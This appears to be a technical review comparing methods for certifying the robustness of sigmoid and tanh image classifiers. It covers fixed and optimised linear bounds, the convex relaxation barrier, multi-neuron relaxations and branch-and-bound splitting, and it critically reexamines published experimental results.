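Zhang and colleagues compared fixed rules on 20 sigmoid networks that have weights of both signs and were trained by other researchers. Nine are fully connected, with three to six layers of 50 to 500 neurons. The other eleven are convolutional, with each neuron receiving input from only a 3 × 3 patch of the previous layer. The networks classify handwritten digits, clothing images or small colour photographs. Each rule is scored by the certified radius it gives, averaged over 100 images.

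VeriNet's lines gave the largest average on 13 networks and DeepCert's on the other seven. RobustVerifier's gave the smallest on all 20, between 0.6% and 22% below the best of the three.

The count of 13 to 7 is weaker evidence than it seems, because on 14 of the 20 networks the averages for VeriNet and DeepCert differ by only 0.0001, one unit in the last printed digit. In a later table of the same networks, every average is within 0.0001 of its earlier value, yet DeepCert is ahead on two networks where it was behind, and the tools tie on two others. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a small difference in an average reflects a big difference on individual images. That is possible, but they print only averages and standard deviations, which don't show whether it happened here.

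The experiments used versions of all the rules rewritten in Python, so the results for "VeriNet" measure its lines and not the complete tool, which can also split a hard problem into easier ones. This makes the comparison of lines fairer, but the results are little help in choosing which tool to install.

### The endpoint rule wins on one architecture and loses on the other

Of the same 20 networks, 11 are convolutional and nine are fully connected. NeWise, which uses the endpoint rule, certified a larger average radius than the other three tools on every convolutional network, and a smaller one than both VeriNet and DeepCert on every fully connected network. The table compares NeWise with RobustVerifier and with the better of VeriNet and DeepCert on each network.

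| Networks | NeWise against the better of VeriNet and DeepCert | NeWise against RobustVerifier |
|---|---|---|
| convolutional, digits (6) | +1% to +35% | +3% to +74% |
| convolutional, clothing (3) | +4% to +6% | +12% to +17% |
| convolutional, colour photographs (2) | +0.6% and +2% | +1% and +8% |
| fully connected, digits (5) | −7% to −12% | +1% to +11% |
| fully connected, clothing (2) | −10% on both | +7% and +8% |
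| fully connected, colour photographs (2) | −11% on both | −2% and −0.6% |

The losses on the fully connected networks are 5% to 12% against VeriNet and DeepCert separately. Most of these differences are larger than any between VeriNet and DeepCert, and they have the same sign on every network of a given architecture, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The median gain on convolutional networks is only about 5%. The 35% comes from a single eight-layer network, where the average radius rose from 0.0882 to 0.1191. Four of the digit networks have five filters per layer, and their gains were 5%, 6%, 6% and 35% for four, five, six and eight layers. Depth may explain the jump, but one eight-layer network is not enough to tell. The gain of up to 122.22% on convolutional networks given in the paper's introduction is again in the standard deviation, relative to RobustVerifier. It comes from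 the same eight-layer network, where the average radius rose by 74% in that comparison.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to be monotonic, because neurons in the same layer share their weights. They offer this as "one possible reason" and did not test it.

Sharing weights does not make a network monotonic in the sense of their theorem. In a grey image, a pixel away from the border is multiplied by all nine weights of every filter. The theorem's condition on the first layer would therefore require all the weights in all the filters to have the same sign, but a filter that detects edges needs weights of both signs.

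Another possible reason is that each pixel feeds fewer neurons in a convolutional network, so the worst input can push each neuron closer to the end of its interval. By the earlier estimate for random weights, if a pixel feeds n equally influential neurons, the worst input moves each of them on average roughly 1/√n of the way from the midpoint to the end. This is 15% with five filters, where a pixel feeds 45 neurons, and 14% in a fully connected network with 50 neurons per layer. Although these figures are nearly the same, the endpoint rule won on every five-filter network and lost by about 10% on the fully connected networks with 50 neurons per layer, so the number of neurons per pixel in the first layer can't be the whole explanation either.

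The networks also came from several sources, so the two architectures may have been trained differently. A direct test would measure, on both architectures, how close each neuron's worst-case value is to the end of its interval.

Every radius that a sound rule certifies is valid, so a verifier can run both the area rule and the endpoint rule on each image and keep the larger radius. This doubles the running time, because all the rules do the same constant amount of work per neuron, but the time is still short. In the Python code, the endpoint rule took 154 seconds per image on the largest fully connected network, which has 3,010 neurons, and 15 seconds on the eight-layer convolutional network, which has almost five times as many.

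### Optimised lines with one hidden layer

On networks with one hidden layer, a search can find the best lines for the output, because every local maximum is a global one. Zhang and colleagues tested their Algorithm 1 on 20 such architectures, each trained once with sigmoid and once with tanh. Half the architectures are convolutional, with one to five filters, and half are fully connected, with 50 to 250 neurons. The images show digits and clothing.

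The gains in the main text, up to 160.66%, are again in the standard deviation of the radius. On the network with the 160.66% gain, the average radius rose by 65%, from 0.0428 with RobustVerifier to 0.0706. The appendix gives the averages for all 40 networks. The table compares Algorithm 1 with the better of VeriNet and DeepCert on each network.

| Networks (10 of each) | Median gain in average radius | Range |
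|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, convolutional | 31% | 15% to 61% |
| sigmoid, fully connected | 27% | 22% to 42% |
| tanh, convolutional | 38% | 17% to 71% |
| tanh, fully connected | 23% | 16% to 45% |

The strongest evidence for judging lines by the bound at the output comes from networks with one hidden layer. Every input interval in these networks is exact, so any gain comes from choosing better lines on the same intervals. DualApp, which improves on the area rule without using the output, gained only 1.6% over VeriNet on a sigmoid network with one layer of 50 neurons. Algorithm 1 gained 28% and 27% over VeriNet on two networks of that shape.

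This comparison omits NeWise, which the same authors found to be the best fixed rule on deeper convolutional networks. The gain over the best available fixed rule may therefore be smaller on the convolutional half than the comparison shows.

The search may also have stopped too early. The standard deviations in the main text and the appendix match for the fixed rules but differ for Algorithm 1 (0.0358 and 0.0306 on one network). Algorithm 1 starts from random touching points, so two runs could produce this difference. But a search that reached the best lines would certify the same radius from any start. If the tables come from two runs, some searches stopped before reaching the optimum, and the full gain could be larger than the one in the table.

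Algorithm 1 took 0.3 to 3 seconds per image, roughly 5 to 30 times as long as the fixed rules, which took 0.03 to 0.11 seconds.

### Searches on deeper networks

With more hidden layers, a search is no longer guaranteed to find the best lines. Zhang and colleagues cite Wu and Zhang's experiments as evidence that FROWN does not always certify a larger radius than the fixed rules. FROWN can choose any of the lines that VeriNet, DeepCert and NeWise draw, so where it certifies a smaller radius than one of them, the cause must be the search, not the set of lines. The search may have stopped at a local maximum or run out of steps. FROWN also took minutes per image, while the fixed rules took seconds.

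The automated search of 2024, which tunes two numbers for the whole network, greatly improved some bounds, but this did not always change the verification result. On the convolutional sigmoid network mentioned under the third view, it raised the certified bound at the larger radius by about ten, but the bound stayed negative and so proved nothing. How much the search helps a user depends on how often it raises a negative bound above zero.

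### Random networks and weak starting intervals

Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN in two experiments on randomly generated networks. Each network has four sigmoid layers and a linear output layer, with 5 to 1,000 neurons per layer, and there are five networks of each size. Each input ranges over [−1, 1], and the tools compute a lower bound on the sum of the outputs. One experiment varies the distribution of the random weights.

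To make the comparison fairer to α-CROWN, they let it run for 300 steps, three times its default and the same number as α-sig. They also set its target to a value it could not reach, because it otherwise stops as soon as it has proved the property.

The starting intervals were not matched in the same way. α-sig used loose intervals from interval bound propagation, while α-CROWN normally computes its own by backsubstitution. Because the two tools may draw their lines on different intervals, the comparison does not measure the lines alone. If α-sig does better despite its loose intervals, the result favours its search, but if it does worse, the intervals may be the cause.

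Wide input intervals can severely limit what optimising the slopes achieves. In a network with 100 neurons per layer and standard normal weights, if every first-layer output can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, interval propagation gives a typical second-layer neuron an input interval of about [−40, 40]. On that interval, the steepest supporting upper line has a slope of only 0.022, and its height at 0 is 0.89, while the sigmoid is 0.5 there. The flattest upper line is practically the constant 1. No choice of slope can make the upper or the lower bound tight near the midpoint.

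Their score is also hard to interpret. It is the difference between the two certified bounds as a percentage of α-CROWN's bound. Suppose the bounds are 0.1 for α-CROWN and 0.2 for α-sig, an improvement of 100%. Adding 10 to the output bias does not change any line in the network, but the bounds become 10.1 and 10.2, and the improvement falls to about 1%.

Randomly generated networks are useful for testing an optimiser at many sizes, but they have no correct class, so a better bound on the sum of their outputs doesn't lead to more proofs. Testing whether better bounds lead to more proofs requires trained networks and a property that matters.

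### Counting proofs before and after optimisation

In the most recent comparison, published in 2026, Kern and colleagues counted the proofs produced by α-CROWN and by their own tool, SLiR. They ran both on two digit networks with six layers of 500 neurons, one with sigmoid and one with tanh, at a fixed radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). Each tool computed bounds from its starting lines, then optimised the lines in 20 steps for the lower bounds and 20 for the upper bounds.

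The table gives the number of images out of 100 proved robust and the total running time. The SLiR rows are for its exact variant, which computes the critical points by formula.

| Network | Tool | Proved at the start | Proved after optimisation | Time at the start | Time after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | α-CROWN | 27 | 33 | 16 s | 3,185 s |
| sigmoid | SLiR | 29 | 33 | 205 s | 4,966 s |
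| tanh | α-CROWN | 10 | 20 | 19 s | 3,579 s |
| tanh | SLiR | 16 | 21 | 201 s | 4,953 s |

Optimisation helped in every row. For α-CROWN, it added six proofs on the sigmoid network and doubled the number on the tanh network, but multiplied the running time by almost 200. Each additional proof took about 9 minutes on the sigmoid network and 6 minutes on the tanh network.

These times were measured on four processor cores, and graphics processors would shorten them. Part of the work was also avoidable, because the tools optimised the bounds on both sides of the margin and a robustness proof needs only one. A verifier can also skip the images it has already proved robust with its starting lines, and stop optimising the others as soon as the bound crosses zero.

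The sample is small. Six additional proofs out of 100 images give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the true rate. There is only one network for each activation function, and both have the same shape. After optimisation, the two tools verify the same number of images on the sigmoid network and differ by one on the tanh network, which is too small a difference to rank them.

#### Does the starting rule still matter?

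Before optimisation, the choice of starting lines mattered a good deal on the tanh network, where SLiR proved 16 images and α-CROWN only 10. SLiR starts from lines that minimise the area, while α-CROWN starts from a hand-written rule. Kern and colleagues show an interval on which α-CROWN's tanh lines enclose an area of 7.48, compared with 4.54 for SLiR's. Optimisation reduced SLiR's lead from six images to one on the tanh network and from two to none on the sigmoid network.

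On these networks, 20 steps of optimisation were enough to make up for poor starting lines, at least in the number of images proved. But some of the apparent gain from optimisation comes only from repairing those lines. On tanh, optimisation let α-CROWN prove ten more images, while SLiR, which starts from least-area lines, proved five more.

The better starting bounds need not take long to compute. SLiR took about 200 seconds because it finds the least-area lines by 100 rounds of gradient descent, which lets it handle activation functions that have no known formula for these lines. For sigmoid and tanh, VeriNet's rule gives the same lines almost directly. A verifier that used this rule should start with about 29 and 16 proofs in roughly the time α-CROWN takes.

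It is unclear whether more steps would widen or close the gap between the tools. Kern and colleagues limited the number of steps, not the running time, and their 20 steps are few compared with the 300 in the α-sig experiments. If each step took the same time, α-CROWN would need about 13 hours to run 300 steps on the 100 sigmoid images.

#### A third S-shaped function

Kern and colleagues also tested the function 1 − e^(−e^x), which they call LogLog, on convolutional networks. It is S-shaped, rising from 0 to 1 with its inflection point at 0, but its two halves are not mirror images. SLiR has no formula for LogLog's critical points, so it must use its piecewise linear curves. α-CROWN failed on these networks, producing invalid numbers.

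On the digit network, at a radius of 8/255, three programs that minimise area by different methods proved almost the same number of the 100 images robust. SOL proved 24, LinSyn proved 23, and SLiR proved 23 with its starting lines. Optimising those lines raised SLiR's count to 32. An attack found misclassified inputs for 15 of the images, so at most 85 could be proved robust.

On the network for colour photographs, at a radius of 1/255, the three programs proved 27, 27 and 26 images robust, and optimisation raised SLiR's count only to 28. The two extra proofs took over three hours. Kern and colleagues suggest that the input intervals were wider on the digit network, which would leave more room for adjusting slopes. They did not test this, but it is consistent with the automated search of 2024, which on one network also helped only at the larger radius. At a smaller radius, each sigmoid is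 closer to a straight line on its interval, so the choice of line matters less.

On the digit network, most of the gain from optimisation depended on how SLiR searched for slopes. Its standard search raised the count from 23 to 32, but the count rose only to 25 when SLiR could choose slopes from a wider range than the envelope's. It reached 24 when SLiR kept the envelope's range but adjusted the slopes directly, without the parameter θ that spreads the steps evenly. The best lines were available in all three versions.

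## What the best choice of lines still cannot remove

For the margin 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), the best lines give a certified lower bound of 0.307, but the true minimum is 0.334. The 0.027 gap comes entirely from the second neuron. At the worst-case value z₂ = 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 but its upper envelope is 0.527, so no valid line can close the gap.

Using the whole envelope instead of a single line doesn't help either. At z₂ = 0 the envelope is the straight segment joining the points of the curve at −2 and 0.917. Its height there, 0.527, is a weighted average of σ(−2) and σ(0.917), with the weights (31% and 69%) that make the two inputs average to 0. Any convex region that contains both points of the curve also contains the point (0, 0.527). But the worst case also has z₁ = −2, which requires x₁ = x₂ = −1 and so forces z₂ = 0. The second neuron's envelope doesn't account for this because it depends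 only on the interval of z₂.

The loss depends on where the worst case falls. If z₂ were −2, or anything from 0.917 to 2, the envelope would equal the sigmoid and there would be no loss. Between −2 and 0.917, the envelope is at most 0.055 above the curve. On [−4, 4], which is twice as wide, the largest gap is 0.199, so the possible loss is almost four times as large.

Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, show that a relaxed bound is exact if the real network could produce the values that attain it at every neuron. To test this, they run the real network on the relaxed problem's worst input and subtract the bound from the resulting margin. In the example the difference is 0.334 − 0.307 = 0.027, which is exactly the amount lost to the relaxation. In general the difference is at least as large as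 the loss, because the real network may have a different worst input.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They replace each activation function by its two envelopes and find the smallest margin that the relaxed network allows. This problem is a linear program for ReLU networks. It is convex but not linear for sigmoid and tanh, because their envelopes are partly curved.

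With fixed input intervals, bounding lines can at best match this minimum, because valid lines never cross the envelopes.

α-CROWN can beat a linear program by tightening the intervals during its search, but only if the program uses looser intervals. Suppose that a solver also computes each interval, layer by layer, from the relaxed problem. The intervals of the first layer are exact for both methods. In the second layer, the search cannot find narrower intervals than the solver does. Any line that is valid on the search's intervals is then also valid on the solver's, so the same argument applies to every later layer and to the output.

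Salman and colleagues prove their main equivalence for a class of functions that includes ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. They also show that keeping the true activation functions and taking the dual of the original, non-convex problem gives only the same bound as the envelopes.

Their measurements, however, cover only ReLU networks. They solved the full sequence of linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years. One network for classifying handwritten digits had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on deliberately altered images (adversarial training). At a radius of 0.1, a verifier with fixed lines failed to certify 71.3% of the test images, and the full linear programs failed on 61.6%. An exact solver, limited to one hour per image, left 34.4% uncertified, and an attack found errors on 15.9%. At least 27% of the images were therefore robust, but no choice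 of lines could certify them.

The gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. For a network of the same shape trained directly to improve its relaxed bounds, the figures at the same radius were 18% for fixed lines, 17% for the linear programs and 14% for the exact solver. Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea by adding a penalty for loose relaxations to the training loss. They report higher certified accuracy in all their experiments, including those on ReLU networks.

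These works report no comparable measurement of the barrier for sigmoid or tanh networks. The theorems establish that a limit exists for these networks, but not how many robust images it prevents from being certified.

### Constraints that involve more than one neuron

The convex hull of all the values the network can compute would give the exact margin, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. But finding that hull is as hard as the original problem, so practical methods relax a piece of the network larger than one activation function but smaller than the whole network.

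Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, bound a ReLU neuron's output in terms of its separate inputs, whereas the usual relaxation uses only their weighted sum z. They prove that their tightest upper bound can be lower than the usual one by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. Describing this bound can require exponentially many planes, but an algorithm can find the plane most violated at a given point in linear time.

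Their fast algorithm uses this to update the bounds. It runs backsubstitution, finds the worst input, carries the relaxed values forward to each neuron, and replaces the neuron's upper bound with the plane that excludes those values. They report that it verified more than an exact solution of the standard linear program.

Their theorem covers only the ReLU, but the idea also works in the sigmoid example. Over the box of inputs,

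σ(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.619 + 0.310x₁ − 0.190x₂.

This plane equals the sigmoid's value, 0.5, at x₁ = x₂ = −1. Together with the tangent at −2 for the first neuron, it certifies a margin of 0.334, the true minimum. In terms of the neurons' inputs, the plane is the tangent 0.25z₂ + 0.5 plus a correction of 0.0596(z₁ + 2). The tangent alone is too low near z₂ = −2, but z₂ can be close to −2 only when z₁ is close to 0, and there the correction is large enough to lift the plane above the curve. The slope limits that α-sig and SLiR enforce therefore apply only to bounds that depend on a single z.

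Other methods constrain the outputs of several neurons jointly. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, argue that doing this for every neuron takes too much computation. They select a small number of neurons with the kind of heuristic other verifiers use to decide where to split, derive joint bounds for those, and keep adjustable single-neuron lines everywhere else. The lines must therefore still be chosen, and the method allows separate sets of slopes for selecting the neurons, deriving the joint bounds and the final tightening.

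Adding the method to the verifier Marabou increased the number of queries solved by 49% and cut running time by 17% on fully connected networks for handwritten digits. The baseline is Marabou's own procedure, so these figures don't show how the method compares with a strong search over single-neuron lines.

PRIMA, a tool by Müller and colleagues, approximates the convex hulls of groups of neurons, so it can pass the single-neuron barrier. It supports sigmoid and tanh, and Shi and colleagues list its results on eight digit-classification networks, four sigmoid and four tanh, with 100 images per network. PRIMA proved 444 of the 800 images robust, compared with 252 for DeepPoly, which uses fixed lines. However, α,β-CROWN proved 553 with optimised lines, without joint constraints or splitting, and was ahead of PRIMA on every network. The PRIMA figures come from its own paper, so the computing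 conditions may differ.

Combining hull methods with slope optimisation is not straightforward. Kern and colleagues point out that a more recent hull method by Ma and colleagues does not support slope optimisation.

### Splitting the input interval

The other way past the barrier is to split a neuron's input interval and prove the property on each part. Suppose the verifier splits z₂ at 0 in the example. On [−2, 0] the upper line is the chord, which equals 0.5 at 0. On [0, 2] the verifier can use the tangent at 0, which also equals 0.5 there. With the tangent at −2 for the first neuron, both halves certify 0.334, so one split removes the whole loss. No single line could reproduce the new upper bound, which has slope 0.190 on the left half and 0.25 on the right.

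Repeated splitting is known as branch and bound, and each split can double the number of subproblems. Shi and colleagues built GenBaB to do this for general activation functions on top of α,β-CROWN. It first tries to prove the property without splitting. If that fails, it works through a pool of subproblems as follows:

1. It takes a subproblem and estimates, for each neuron, how much a split would raise the certified bound.
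2. It splits the most promising neuron's interval at a point from a table computed in advance.
3. It bounds both parts, adding the split itself as a constraint.
4. It discards every part with a positive bound and returns the others to the pool.

The proof is complete when the pool is empty. To save time, GenBaB does not recompute the intervals of the other neurons after a split.

A full backsubstitution per neuron would take too long for the estimate in step 1, so GenBaB saves a linear bound on each neuron's input, in terms of the network's inputs, from the initial run. For each candidate split, it redraws the lines, carries the output bound back only as far as the neuron being split, and then substitutes the saved bound.

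Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on adversarially trained networks for small colour photographs, at a radius of 1/255. They removed images that CROWN's fixed lines could already certify and images that an attack could make the network misclassify, and kept up to 100 of the rest. The table gives the number of images proved robust with a limit of 300 seconds per image. "Simple splitting" chooses neurons by a rule adapted from ReLU networks and always cuts the interval in the middle.

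| Network (layers × width) | Optimised lines, no splitting | Simple splitting | With GenBaB's choice of neuron | With its choice of split point as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

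Splitting raised the total from 157 to 255. Most of the gain depended on choosing the right neuron, while the choice of split point added at most one image per network.

Choosing the split point may add so little because of the criterion used. GenBaB's table contains the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts. This is the area rule again, with the same weakness. With least-area lines on [−2, 2], the total area is smallest for splits at about 1.2 and −1.2, where it is 0.151, compared with 0.163 for a split at 0. But splitting the second neuron at 1.2 leaves the certified margin at 0.307, because z₂ = 0 is still under the same straight segment of the envelope. Splitting at −1.2 gives at most 0.327, and only the split at 0 gives 0.334.

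### Does the line matter less after a split?

On a short interval every sensible line is close to the curve, so with enough splits the choice of rule hardly affects the final bound, though it does affect how many splits are needed. The table gives the certified margin in the example when the first neuron keeps its tangent at −2 and the second neuron's upper line follows different rules. After the split, the bound is the worse of the two halves' bounds.

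| Second neuron's upper line | No split | Split at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| area rule | 0.307 | 0.300 |
| endpoint rule | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| best line for the output | 0.307 | 0.334 |

Only the line chosen for the output benefits from the split. The area rule does slightly worse after the split, because on [0, 2] it selects the tangent at 1, which is 0.034 above the sigmoid at 0. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the old line, which remains valid, but then the split brings no improvement.

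If the verifier uses the area rule for both neurons, the bound on the margin starts at −0.075. Splitting the first neuron at 0 raises the bound for the left half to only −0.021. A second split, at −1, completes the proof with three subproblems. With the best lines, the verifier needs no split.

Shi and colleagues do not report an experiment that keeps the splitting procedure fixed and varies the lines. Their results on the eight networks that classify digits give some indirect evidence, because VeriNet also splits but uses fixed lines. They could not run VeriNet on the convolutional networks because they lacked a licence for a solver it needs. The table gives the number of images proved robust out of 100 and leaves out PRIMA.

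| Network | CROWN, fixed lines, no splitting | VeriNet, fixed lines and splitting | α,β-CROWN, optimised lines, no splitting | GenBaB, optimised lines and splitting | No error found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 53 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 63 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 49 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| sigmoid, convolutional | 65 | – | 84 | 92 | 97 |
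| tanh, 6 × 100 | 18 | 31 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| tanh, 6 × 200 | 24 | 30 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| tanh, 9 × 100 | 44 | 16 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| tanh, convolutional | 55 | – | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Across all eight networks, optimising the lines added 182 proofs to CROWN's 371, and splitting then added 32 more. Some of the 182 only make up for CROWN's poor starting lines on tanh. Shi and colleagues attribute the small gains from splitting on two of the networks to initial bounds that were too loose for it to help, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness. If they are right, good lines matter before the first split, since they determine how far splitting still has to raise the bound.

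On the sigmoid networks, VeriNet's fixed lines with splitting did about as well as optimised lines without splitting. On each tanh network, VeriNet verified fewer than half as many images. The two tools also differ in their solvers and in how they carry bounds through the network, so the choice of lines may not explain the whole difference.
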